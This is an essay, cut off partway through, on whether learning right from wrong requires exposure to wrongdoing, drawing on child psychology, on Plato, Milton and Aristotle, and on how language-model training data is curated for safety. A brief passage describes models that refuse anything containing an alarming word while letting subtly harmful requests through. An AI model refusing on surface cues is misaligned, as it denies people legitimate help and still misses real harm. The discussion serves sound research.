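# Does learning right from wrong require exposure to wrongdoing? Evidence from children and from the training data of language models

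## What moral competence is, what counts as exposure, and how training text is curated

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. The web contains plenty of cruelty, fraud and abuse, in forms such as murder reports, scam emails, racist jokes, survivors' memoirs and crime novels. A developer can delete much of this before training begins, and has to decide whether doing so would improve the model. A model trained without descriptions of cruelty may be less likely to produce cruel text, or it may fail to recognise cruelty when a user asks for help with it.

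Developers have not settled on one way to handle harmful text in training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and similar content, along with personal data, out of the corpus, and then separately training a copy of the model on the principles it should follow. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) warned that removing harmful text outright risks losing valuable information, and they rewrote a great deal of it instead. Some developers say they base their approach on child-rearing, and parents face an older version of the same question, which is whether a child could learn right from wrong without ever doing, suffering, seeing or hearing of a wrong.

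### The parts of moral competence

Moral competence is the ability to notice that something is morally at stake, judge it, give reasons for the judgement and act on it. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* describes a different division by the psychologist James Rest, in which a person moves from awareness through judgement and intention to behaviour. Rest's sequence has no separate step for giving reasons, but that step is important for language models because their reasons are often the easiest thing to test.

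Suppose that Ben, at nursery, pulls a toy truck out of Ana's hands while Leo looks on. Leo first has to notice that Ana didn't offer the truck, since the same movement would be harmless if she had. In *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2018) presented 96 Chinese children aged three to five with stories about giving, stealing, losing and abandoning things. The three-year-olds already understood that stealing a thing does not make it yours. Children understood gifts as adults do only at four, and lost and abandoned things only at five. The three-year-olds may have succeeded partly by using a simpler rule, that things belong to whoever had them first, which gives the right answer about theft but the wrong one about gifts.

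Next, Leo judges that the grab broke a moral rule, not just a convention. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* reviews interview studies in which preschoolers distinguish moral rules, such as the one against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. They treat moral violations as more serious, and as wrong regardless of what authorities say.

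If an adult asks Leo why the grab was wrong, he might answer "it was hers and she's crying" or "the teacher gets cross". In both cases he judges the grab wrong, but only the first answer relates to what makes it wrong.

Finally, moral competence includes acting. Leo can protest, as children do spontaneously from about age three when someone harms others or violates their rights. Ben can give the truck back, or leave it alone next time. Ben's part is harder because he has to go without the truck, while Leo gives up little by protesting.

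### Knowing that an act is wrong and not doing it

Recognition (knowing that an act is wrong) does not guarantee conduct (not doing it), and young children show this gap quite predictably. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented stickers each. Some of the children could share them with a child who would visit later; others said how many they ought to share. Children of every age said that they and others should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so.

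The evidence counted against weak willpower as the explanation. Scores on tests of self-control did not account for the change with age, and in a second study the younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. Children who meant to share and then gave in to temptation would probably have predicted that they would share. Smith and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds know the norm, but that it carries more weight at later ages when following it means giving something up.

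A study of bullying, *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, found a similar gap between children's judgments and the feelings they expected to have. Children heard stories about acts such as stealing another child's chocolate or pushing another child off a swing. In 99% of responses they said the act was not okay, but when they imagined being the wrongdoer, 42% of the feelings they expected were positive.

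The children in the sticker study did not lack information about selfishness, so exposing them to more stories about selfish children might not have supplied what was missing. Conversely, a learner's good behavior in an experiment is weak evidence that it could explain why behaving badly would have been wrong.

The same split appears in work on models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding moral reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. Someone can be excellent at one and poor at the other. Models mostly seem to be better at the first. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour.

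### Predicting verdicts and reasoning morally

A system can also reach the right verdict without the competence it suggests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar distinguish predicting what people will say about a case from reasoning about it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy with a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. Such a program would not be competent at mathematics, because it would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

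Language models first learn to predict what people write, so they may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable ability behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, after work by Haas and colleagues. Most tests could not detect it. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral abilities, and all but one tested verdicts. Just under half also asked for reasons, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

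Researchers paid even less attention to whether models notice what matters morally. A test case of a few sentences usually makes this obvious, which Snoswell and colleagues describe as doing 99% of the work for the model. Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and three of the six models they tested were worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant facts. Those models were from 2024 and early 2025. Lazar reports that models now do better than humans, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of written cases, and that irrelevant detail no longer confuses them.

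Models are also good at listing the considerations that bear on a moral dilemma. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking schemes for dilemmas that professional philosophers had already written schemes for. Three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what was in the philosophers' schemes. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so this measure probably does not separate strong reasoners from weak ones. Writing an analysis of the dilemma was harder, and the gap was much wider, with the small model scoring about 54% and the leading three around 70%.

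Today's best models recognise wrongs in text very well after training on text that contains many examples of wrongdoing, but this does not show that they needed those examples to learn to do so. Lazar asks instead why models learn good moral reasoning at all when their training data contains so much that is obviously bad.

### Four forms of exposure

Exposure to wrongdoing means committing a wrong, suffering one, witnessing one or being told about one. In the truck example, Ben commits the wrong, Ana suffers it, Leo witnesses it, and Ana's brother hears about it at supper.

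Research on children and violence shows why it helps to distinguish kinds of exposure. *Indirect violence exposure and mental health symptoms among an urban public-school population* reports that some studies separate being a victim of violence, witnessing it and hearing about it, and that these often find worse mental health the physically closer the child was. Hearing about violence would then carry the lowest risk. Other studies report direct and indirect exposure together, so a parent cannot use the combined figure to judge whether a sad story does any harm.

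A model in its first stage of training can have only the last form of exposure, because it only processes text. In later stages it produces its own behaviour, and it can behave badly and be rewarded for it, which is the closest it comes to committing a wrong.

Learners can be told about wrongdoing in more or less detail. A memoir of abuse describes it at length. The rule "don't take other people's toys" is about the least exposure possible, because it names a kind of wrong without describing an instance of it. Anyone who claims that a learner needs no exposure at all should say whether the learner can still be taught such rules.

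### Necessary, helpful or harmful

People who argue about exposure to wrongdoing often fail to distinguish three claims: that it is necessary for moral competence, that it helps, and that it harms. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The strongest claim is that exposure is necessary. In principle, a single learner who could notice, judge, explain and act without any exposure would refute it. Supporting it would require learners who had plenty of moral teaching but no exposure, and who all lacked some part of competence. Nobody can raise a child that way. A developer can get closer with a model, and researchers have tested models trained on filtered corpora, but filters miss some harmful text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, note that harmful examples remain even in corpora selected for their educational content.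 A competent model trained on such a corpus shows that little exposure is enough, but not that exposure is unnecessary.

To show that exposure helps, a study must compare learners who differ only in how much exposure they had, and find that those with more do better on a specified part of moral competence. But exposure rarely comes alone. If one corpus contains descriptions of fraud along with explanations of why fraud is wrong, and the other contains neither, a model trained on the first might do better entirely because of the explanations.

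Showing that exposure does harm requires the same kind of comparison, with the exposed learners doing worse. This comparison is difficult to make with children because a violent home usually differs from a peaceful one in many other ways.

The three claims are also more compatible than they sound. Exposure could be necessary in small amounts and harmful in large ones. Stories about theft could help a learner recognize theft while also making it seem more normal. Proof that exposure harms conduct would therefore not settle whether learners need exposure to recognize wrongdoing.

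Experiments on models often measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. This covers only one sort of conduct, and a model can score well by refusing anything that contains an alarming word. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of that strategy with the example of a model that rejects a call to shoot immigrants but lets through a friendly proposal to donate a boat so that they can go home.

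### How a language model is trained

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token a little more probable. This repeats across the whole corpus. Sam and colleagues trained experimental models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 600 billion tokens.

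The result is a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. If given the first half of a threatening letter, it tends to write the second half. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected or specially written text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and on data about which of two answers people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is trained to favor those that score higher. Lazar describes and partly supports a theory that the base model holds a huge number of possible personas, or characters, and that post-training makes one of them dominant. If that is right, the model still holds the villainous personas it learned from the corpus.

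Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, which need not have anything to do with morality. Earlier researchers had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour, so Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics problems and then tested them for safety again. If a model stops behaving safely after this kind of training, it had not learned the behaviour very deeply.

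### Five ways to curate

Curated training is the deliberate choice of training text. A developer can remove, rewrite, label, order or add.

Curators have to find harmful text before they can remove it. Maini and colleagues had language models score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then used such scores to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. They gave each page the higher of two automatic ratings because they preferred flagging a harmless page to missing a harmful one.

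Rewriting, which they call recontextualisation, aims to keep the facts and explain the harm. In one of their examples, a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent gently explains what lynching was. Rewriting can lose information too. The opening of the conversation leaves out the place, the year and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs, which is arguably the most damning fact on the page.

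Labelling keeps harmful text in the training data but marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content throughout harmful passages, so that the model learned to associate the tag with such content. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure can drop any continuation that seems likely to be followed by the tag.

Ordering changes when material appears in training. Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining, then added material such as rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. They compared these models with one trained only on safe text throughout.

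Developers can also add text that isn't on the web. Maini and colleagues turned some of the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone asks for help with the harm and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Because the added text is based on harmful pages, it still involves some exposure. Of the five methods, only removal is designed simply to reduce exposure, while the others mostly change its form, its timing or what surrounds it.

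### Text that shows how and text that shows that

Some harmful text mainly gives instructions, such as a protocol for making a nerve agent. Other text shows that an act is wrong, such as a survivor's account of a gas attack. Developers have reasons unrelated to the model's character for deleting the protocol.

Filtering for security aims to produce a model that cannot help an attacker, however the attacker asks. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) summarizes two results. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found that harmful capability fell while scores on standard tests held steady. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on such filtered text resist later attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning far better than models that rely on post-training. The right test of this filtering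 is whether a determined person can extract the knowledge from the model, so ignorance counts as success.

Filtering for character aims to produce a model that is not disposed to help an attacker. Ignorance may undermine this aim, because a model trained without descriptions of coercive control might help a jealous husband track his wife's phone, mistaking his request for ordinary concern. The security test doesn't measure character, since a callous model could pass it and a decent one could fail because it knows how to make sarin.

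Plenty of text is both an example of wrongdoing and a template for it. A scam email is one such text, and a filter that looks only at the email cannot keep the example while removing the template. The surrounding text also matters. When a page explains the email line by line to warn pensioners, readers learn to recognise the fraud, though a fraudster could still copy the email.

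## Philosophical arguments about whether goodness needs knowledge of evil

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how much a good person needs to know about evil. Plato and the poet John Milton both thought that a mature person should understand vice, and that it is better to study vice than to practise it. In *Republic*, Plato wanted to keep stories about gods committing crimes away from children. In *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against a law that required every book to be approved before printing, Milton wanted adults to be free to read whatever they liked. They disagreed mainly about how contact with vice affects people's behaviour, and neither had much evidence about that.

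### Plato on stories for the young

In the *Republic*, Socrates designs an ideal city and begins the education of its guardians, the class that will defend it, by censoring the stories their nurses tell them. He objects most to the poet Hesiod's tale of the god Cronos, who attacks his father Uranus and is later attacked by his own son.

Socrates argues that a city that wants good guardians should keep young children from hearing stories in which gods fight each other or punish their fathers, even if the stories were true. He reasons that adults can easily shape young children, and that the opinions children form early tend to be permanent. Children can't tell an allegory from a literal account, so explaining that a battle between gods stands for something else doesn't help. They also take gods as models. A young man who has heard about Cronos can tell himself that in punishing his own father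 he is only doing what the greatest gods did.

Socrates objects to stories in which gods and heroes do wrong, or in which God causes evil, but he does not ban all mention of wrongdoing. He would let a poet say that wicked people were miserable because they needed punishment, and that God did them good by punishing them. He would probably also allow a story about an ordinary thief who comes to a bad end.

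Milton raised the best objection to Plato's censorship. People learn bad behaviour in many ways besides books, so a consistent censor would also have to license songs, dances, guitars and conversation. Milton compares the censor to a man who shuts his park gate to keep the crows in. He also supplies a reply for Plato, that the censorship belonged to an imaginary city that regulated all those other things too. The proposal could then work only where someone controls nearly everything a child sees and hears, which parents do not.

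### The judge who learns about injustice late

Later in the *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon suggests that the best doctors are those who have treated the most patients, healthy and sick, and that the best judges are likewise those who have mixed with all sorts of people. Socrates agrees about doctors, and adds that it would even help them to have had every disease themselves. A doctor treats bodies with his mind, so his own bad health does not damage the thing he works with. Socrates thinks judges are different, for these reasons:

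- A judge judges other people's souls by means of his own.
- Growing up among unjust people, and committing injustices, corrupts the soul.
- A corrupt soul judges badly, because it has no pattern of goodness in it and so cannot recognise a good character.
- A good soul can learn what injustice is through long study of other people.

The best judge is therefore an old man who learned about injustice late, as "an alien thing in alien souls".

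Plato concedes to Glaucon that an experienced criminal is good at recognizing other criminals, because he looks for his own tricks in them. But he also suspects honest people for no reason, so as a judge he would convict the innocent. Good young people who have been sheltered are easily fooled by the wicked, so they would acquit the guilty. Committing wrongs thus seems to improve a person's ability to recognize wrongdoers but damage their ability to recognize honest people.

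One might object that Plato treats the two sides unequally. If the crook can't recognise goodness because he has no pattern of it, it is unclear how the good man can recognise injustice without a pattern of injustice. If study can make up for what the good man lacks, a crook could presumably study honest people. A defender of Plato could answer that injustice is a departure from justice, so someone who knows the standard can work out the departures, but knowing a few departures isn't enough to work out the standard. Aristotle gives this some support in *The Nicomachean Ethics* when he says that there are many ways to go wrong and only one to go right. But this answer doesn't explain why good young people are so easy to fool, since they presumably know the standard already. They need to learn how unjust people behave. Paul Shorey, in a footnote to his translation of the *Republic*, quotes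 George Eliot's remark that the higher nature understands the lower only after "a good deal of hard experience".

Plato's late-learning judge has plenty of exposure to wrongdoing. Plato rules out committing wrongs and growing up among wrongdoers, but he lets the judge hear about wrongs and witness them later in life.

### Milton on knowledge and on merit

Milton famously wrote that he could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue". The surrounding passage contains a claim about knowledge and a claim about merit, which are easy to confuse.

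Milton thinks that good and evil grow up together in this world and look so alike that telling them apart is like Psyche's mythical task of sorting a heap of mixed seeds. He argues that nobody can choose wisely or hold back from anything without knowledge of evil, and that people deserve praise for abstaining only if they have faced temptation. In his view, God kept a temptation almost constantly before Adam because Adam's merit lay in abstaining, and without the freedom to choose, Adam would have been a puppet.

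The claim about merit is irrelevant to moral competence. Suppose two shop assistants work for a year without stealing. One has an open till and no supervision, while the other has a till that only the manager can unlock. The first deserves more credit, and her employer has better evidence that she is honest. But she may know no more about theft than the second, who might have behaved just as well with an open till.

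Temptation might also change people. Milton says that trial purifies us, which suggests that people who resist temptation get better at resisting it. That would affect how they behave, but it is a causal claim, and Milton supports it mainly with the religious premise that people are born impure.

Milton's claim about knowledge is more persuasive, at least for wrongs that resemble something innocent. A bribe can look like a gift, and a person who had only ever heard of gifts might accept one with a clear conscience. The claim is less persuasive for plain cruelty, which doesn't look much like anything good. Milton also limits it to people as they are since the Fall, so he doesn't claim that every possible mind must learn good through evil.

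The exposure Milton recommends is also fairly mild. He asks how anyone could explore "the regions of sin and falsity" more safely than by reading. On children, he mostly concedes Plato's point. He compares dangerous books to strong drugs that mature readers can make into medicines, and he accepts that "children and childish men" lack this skill and may be urged to abstain. His only objection is that licensing could never forcibly stop them from reading such books.

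### Aristotle on practice, and what telling leaves out

Plato's judge and Milton's reader both need to know about vice, but Aristotle thought knowledge counts for little in having a virtue. He held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. They acquire vices through practice too, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. A child who gets used to grabbing will become a grabber, and Aristotle says the habits people form from their youth make "all the difference".

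If Aristotle is right that we learn virtue as we learn crafts, by practice, then committing wrongs is a poor way to learn not to commit them. But nobody learns the lyre without playing wrong notes, and a good teacher uses them. Similarly, a child might learn honesty partly because her father catches her lying. Aristotle could answer that uncorrected wrong notes produce bad players, and he does say that learners need teachers because practice can make them either good or bad. But I don't see how his conclusion can keep its full strength after that answer, since it allows that people can learn from wrongs that are corrected.

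 Bad practice would make bad character only when nobody corrects it, and a corrected wrong might even teach something that good behaviour doesn't.

The classicist Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains why Aristotle thinks habit has to come before reasons. A learner needs "the that", the knowledge that certain acts are just or noble, before she can profit from "the because", the explanation of why they are. A child may believe her parents when they tell her that sharing is just, but she makes the judgement her own only by sharing and coming to enjoy it for what it is. The younger children in the sticker study, who said that they should share equally and then didn't, seem to have held the belief without making it their own.

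Moral testimony means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word. It can give a learner a true belief, but understanding takes more. On Burnyeat's account, she first lacks practice in acting well and later lacks reasons, so her lack of understanding does not show that she must see or suffer wrongs. Belief based on testimony still has some worth. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who takes good advice below the man who knows for himself, but still calls him good.

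A frightened recruit, however, doesn't enjoy standing his ground. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Marta Jimenez's book *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, John Cooper and Sarah Broadie object that learners can't take pleasure in virtuous acts until they already love what is noble, so the pleasure can't be what teaches them to love it. Jimenez replies that people start out with some tendency to love the noble, and that shame strengthens it. The reviewer doubts that Aristotle would agree, because Aristotle says that the virtues don't arise in us by nature.

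Howard Curzer, whom Jimenez also opposes, thinks that pain drives the learner's progress. If this pain is regret for something the learner has done, then doing wrong is a normal part of moral education. But on Jimenez's account, people can also feel shame about a failure that hasn't happened yet. The Trojan hero Hector can be ashamed of a retreat he never makes, so imagining a wrong might also cause the pain that drives progress.

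### The argument from contrast

According to a more abstract argument, nobody could have the concept of wrong without encountering wrongs. Having a concept means being able to sort what falls under it from what doesn't, and learners get this ability only from examples of both. Someone who had met only right acts would then have no idea of wrong, and perhaps no idea of right either, just as someone who had seen only red things might not know what "red" meant.

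The step about examples is weak because anyone who understands a rule can work out what would break it. A chess beginner who knows that bishops move diagonally also knows that moving one straight ahead is illegal, even if she has never seen anyone try it. Similarly, nobody has seen a nuclear war between two great powers, but people understand what it would be and condemn it.

Plato unintentionally provides an example. Socrates wants the elders to persuade children that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another, and that quarrelling is impious. A child who believed this would know that quarrelling was wrong, even though she thought it had never happened in her city.

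The child may have to know what a quarrel is, as a defender of the argument could reply, but she could put the idea together from other things she knows, without real quarrels. The legal philosopher Stephen Munzer (2012), in *Innocence*, points out that a person can feel pain and remain innocent of evil, so long as she doesn't realise that anyone inflicts pain on purpose. A toddler knows pain from falling over, and doing things on purpose from knocking down towers of bricks. Combining the two gives her the idea of hurting someone on purpose. She still has to learn that she must not do it, probably from a rule or from thinking about how the other person would feel. Neither requires a real victim, and children do condemn acts they know of only from hearsay.

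Aristotle notes that the words "theft", "adultery" and "murder" already imply badness, so nobody needs to examine a series of murders to find out whether murder is ever right. The hard part is deciding whether a particular killing was murder.

The argument from contrast supports a much weaker conclusion than the one it is meant to support. A learner who can judge acts wrong must be able to represent a wrong act, but a described or imagined one is enough, so she doesn't have to commit, suffer or witness one.

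### Innocence and its loss

A person can have the concept of a wrong and still fail to recognize an instance of it. Goldberg (2015), in *Moral Innocence as Illusion and Inability*, borrows an example from Peter French in which an onlooker sees a child getting into a van but doesn't realize that this is a kidnapping. The onlooker may know that kidnapping is wrong, but she doesn't know what it looks like from across the street. She can't learn this from the rule against kidnapping, though she might learn it from a sufficiently detailed description.

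Goldberg argues that moral innocence is more than ignorance. In his main example, a boy of two or three gets excited at a girl's birthday party and tears open her presents. The boy has some idea of good and bad, but he has illusions about which acts are bad and how they affect other people. These illusions keep him from taking part in the exchange of praise and blame.

Other philosophers connect innocence with moral purity, and Goldberg lists Elizabeth Wolgast among them. Goldberg objects that calling someone pure means judging them by moral standards, and that nobody can yet fairly hold the boy to those standards. Munzer keeps part of the older idea by separating the natural innocence of a child of four or five from "mature innocence", a strong resistance to wrongdoing that an adult reaches through reflection and effort. A maturely innocent person can know a great deal about evil, so on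 this view people can learn about it without becoming worse.

The boy at the party loses his illusions partly by doing wrong and meeting mild disapproval, but it isn't clear that he had to do wrong to lose them. Goldberg emphasizes moral imagination, which includes imagining what it is like to be a better person or a scoundrel. A parent who stopped the boy at the first ribbon and asked him how the girl would feel might have taught him as much. But as Goldberg says in a footnote, a person can also use imagination to work out how to be cruel.

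Herbert Morris makes a stronger case for actually doing wrong. In his essay "Lost Innocence", as quoted by Munzer, he finds some good even in the evil that Adam and Eve came to know, because it made possible "a life of a certain depth and scope". Munzer agrees, and adds that they would have been rather uninteresting company before the Fall. Munzer argues that people who have never felt guilt and remorse themselves can hardly appreciate how serious their own wrongs are, or fully grasp what it means to blame others. This is probably the best argument for committing wrongs, since guilt is hard to convey to someone who has never felt it.

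Munzer's own discussion of Jesus counts against the claim that judging wrongdoing well requires having felt guilt. He accepts that if Jesus never sinned, then Jesus never experienced guilt first-hand and his life was less rich than ours in this respect. Few Christians would infer that Jesus was a poor judge of wrongdoing. Munzer could answer that a less rich life does not imply worse judgement, but that would concede that people can judge well without having felt guilt. Even if some experience of guilt is needed, a very small wrong may provide it. Munzer suggests that a child who lies or steals a toy, and understands what she has done, may move closer to moral maturity.

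### What argument leaves to observation

Philosophical argument can show what sort of exposure learners need to acquire a concept, and for the concept of wrong they need a rule or a description. It can also show that recognizing disguised wrongs takes more detailed knowledge. It can't show how much detail is enough, or whether learners who could in principle learn from descriptions alone actually do.

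Philosophical argument is even less help with conduct. Plato's case for censorship depends on whether children copy the admired wrongdoers they hear about. Milton thought that removing temptations leaves the sin intact, because a covetous man who loses his treasure is still covetous. That is true of a man who is already covetous, but Plato would say that stories and bad company helped to make him so. If parents sheltered a child very carefully, Plato would expect her to grow up good but rather easy to fool. Milton would expect her to have the same bad impulses as everyone else and less practice in resisting them. Aristotle would expect her character to depend on what she habitually did. Deciding between these predictions requires evidence from children.

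## What observation of children shows: everyday transgressions, bullying, abuse and war

Nobody has found a child who has never done, suffered or seen a wrong, so nobody can check directly whether such a child would turn out as Plato or Milton expected. But psychologists have watched what happens when ordinary small children hit, bite and climb on things, and have interviewed children who have seen people killed.

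### How interviewers tell a moral rule from a convention

Many of these psychologists use social domain theory, which Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed. According to the theory, children sort rules into kinds, or domains, and learn each kind from different experiences. Breaking a moral rule hurts or wrongs someone, but nothing bad would happen if everyone agreed to drop a convention, such as a rule against wearing a bathing suit to school.

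To find out how a child classifies an act, interviewers ask how serious it is, whether its wrongness depends on authority, and how widely the rule applies. For example, they might ask whether it is okay to shove people and, if the child says no, whether it would be okay if there were no rule against it, or in a country where people shoved each other all the time. A child who had learned only that shoving gets her into trouble should say it is fine wherever nobody minds. Preschoolers usually say it would still be wrong, although they accept that another school could let children wear bathing suits.

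Children begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions around their third birthday, according to Audun Dahl's *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (2014). At that age they start to judge that moral rules apply more widely. By three or four they also give different reasons for the two kinds of rule, and they don't think that people could make hitting acceptable by agreeing to it.

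Social domain theorists think children learn right from wrong largely from what happens when people break rules. If Ben shoves Ana, she cries, whatever the teacher thinks. If Ben comes to school in a bathing suit, nothing much happens until an adult objects. A child who has seen both can notice that Ana's pain doesn't depend on the adult. On this account, ordinary transgressions help children learn, but a child who only watches might learn as much as Ben does.

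Other researchers put less weight on the kind of transgression. Some think what matters is the general relationship between parent and child, such as how responsive or forceful the parent is, regardless of whether the child has hit someone or spilled his food. Interviews can't settle this because children under three mostly can't answer the questions, so researchers have to watch families during the period in which the distinction forms.

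### What mothers do when infants hit, climb and spill

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports on 26 families in the western United States. An observer filmed each infant at home for two and a half hours at 14 months, then returned to 24 of the families at 19 months and 22 at 24 months. An older sibling was always present, and each visit included a meal. The observer asked the mothers to do what they would have done anyway, and later phoned them about unclear cases, such as why a mother had kept her child from opening a particular cabinet.

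Dahl compared three kinds of transgression: harming someone else, endangering oneself (such as by climbing on furniture), and causing inconvenience (such as by spilling food). In 72 visits, mothers intervened in these transgressions 1,861 times, or about once every six minutes. Only 6% of the cases involved harm to others. Breaches of convention were even rarer, at about 2%, and Dahl left them out of the analysis. Infants therefore get little practice with the distinction between moral rules and conventions, which interviewers will ask them about when they are older.

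Dahl expected mothers to insist most on the rule against harming others, because they consider it very important and can't easily prevent breaches in advance. A gate keeps a child off the stairs, but a child can hit whoever is nearby. A child who falls off the couch also learns from the fall, whereas a child who hits his sister feels no pain himself, so he depends on other people's reactions to find out that he has done something wrong.

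The mothers did insist most on this rule, and the infants resisted it least.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Child had already done it when the mother stepped in | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Physical restraint, as a share of the mother's interventions | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Direct orders, as a share of her commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
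| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother gave in or compromised | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Child stopped at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Child protested | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

Mothers were also less gentle when children harmed someone else. If the child got upset, they comforted him or acknowledged what he wanted in 8% of these cases, compared with 41% when children were in danger themselves and 51% in cases of inconvenience. The risk of injury doesn't explain this, because the possible injuries were worse on average when children endangered themselves. When mothers gave a reason for stopping a child from hurting someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time.

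These are averages, and individual mothers varied. About three quarters gave more direct orders over harm than over the other transgressions, but only 43% used more physical restraint. Most of the parents had college degrees, and other families may behave differently.

Dahl takes the infants' greater obedience as a sign that they were sensitive to the difference between the prohibitions, but there are simpler explanations. A bite is over in a second, so a child can obey by not biting again, while a child halfway up a bookcase has to give up the rest of the climb. Direct orders may also work better than suggestions. Dahl checked whether physical restraint was responsible, and found that infants still obeyed most over harm when their mothers hadn't used it. The difference in protests between harm and danger was small enough to be due to chance.

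It is also unclear how much infants learn from their mothers' insistence. Dahl thinks it probably helps them see harming people as a special kind of wrong, but the study recorded the mothers' behavior, not what their children concluded. It also included too few families (26) to test whether the children of more insistent mothers make this distinction earlier.

Dahl cites an experiment in which adults forbade preschoolers an unfamiliar action. Children who saw the action hurt a puppet judged it a moral wrong, without having to do it or suffer it themselves. Those who saw it make a box produce a sound judged it a breach of convention or not wrong at all. So an adult's prohibition may not make an act seem morally wrong unless the child can also see a victim.

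### Infants who hit without provocation

Some psychologists, known as nativists, think children are born with a basis for morality. They point to studies in which infants prefer characters who help others. They also argue that if infants hardly ever hurt anyone without provocation, adults have few chances to teach them that doing so is wrong, so an infant who already dislikes unprovoked harm probably did not learn to dislike it. On this view, infants who do hit people are mostly retaliating.

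*Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (Jarrett, 2015) describes Dahl's finding that infants often hit people who had done nothing to them. Dahl asked 74 mothers of infants aged 11 to 24 months about a recent time when their child had hurt someone, and 76% of the incidents they described were unprovoked. In films of 26 families, 49% of the infants' acts of force were unprovoked, 43% were provoked and 8% were accidents. The filmed figure is probably more reliable, since mothers may remember an unprovoked slap better than one in a fight over a toy.

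Much of this force looked like exploration or an attempt to get attention. One mother told Dahl about an 18-month-old who would hit her parents hard in the face when she got excited while playing. Other infants misjudged their strength and hit the dog when they were probably trying to stroke it. Infants who tended to show more pleasure also used more unprovoked force, which is hard to explain if they were hitting out of anger.

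Unprovoked force was most common in the middle of the second year. Infants in the home study used it 0.85 times an hour at 14 months, 1.42 times at 19 months and 1.27 times at 24 months. Provoked force rose throughout. Every infant observed at all three ages hurt somebody on purpose at least once, and 82% did so without provocation or any sign of distress.

"On purpose" here means that the infant meant to hit, not necessarily that she meant to hurt, so Dahl avoids the word "aggression". An infant who slaps her father for fun does wrong only in the limited sense that she breaks a rule she doesn't yet understand. She might learn from the reaction, and Jarrett reports that parents and siblings were especially likely to react badly to unprovoked force.

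This removes one premise of the nativist argument, since infants have plenty of chances to learn from such reactions. It doesn't refute nativism, because infants could have an inborn dislike of harm that is too weak to stop them when they get excited.

The later decline doesn't prove that children learned anything from reactions either, because between one and three they also learn to talk and gain self-control. But a study of infants with their peers suggests that they learn something specific about hurting people. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, watched children in a laboratory at age one, during staged birthday parties, and again at two and a half. At one, 20% used bodily force on another infant, mostly by pushing or pulling. By two and a half, the average amount of force had fallen by about 70% among girls and nearly 90% among boys. Tugging at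 each other's toys fell much less, by roughly 7% among girls and 23% among boys. If the children had simply become calmer, we would expect both behaviors to fall by similar amounts. Perhaps they had learned that hurting people is worse than grabbing, though they may also have learned that other children hit back.

Among the same one-year-olds, those who offered more toys to their peers also used slightly more force on them, which complicates the idea that infants start out good or bad. In *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, Dahl and Martinez point out that helping and hitting both increase during the first two years, and they argue that concern for other people's welfare guides neither at first. Infants may do both because they like interacting with people. By about age three, children judge that helping is good and hitting is wrong, and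 they cite other people's welfare and rights as reasons.

Children therefore use the most force shortly before they begin to judge that force is wrong. One would expect this order if hitting people and seeing what happens helped them to learn, but also if their use of force and their judgement developed independently.

### Children talk about cheating and carers about fairness

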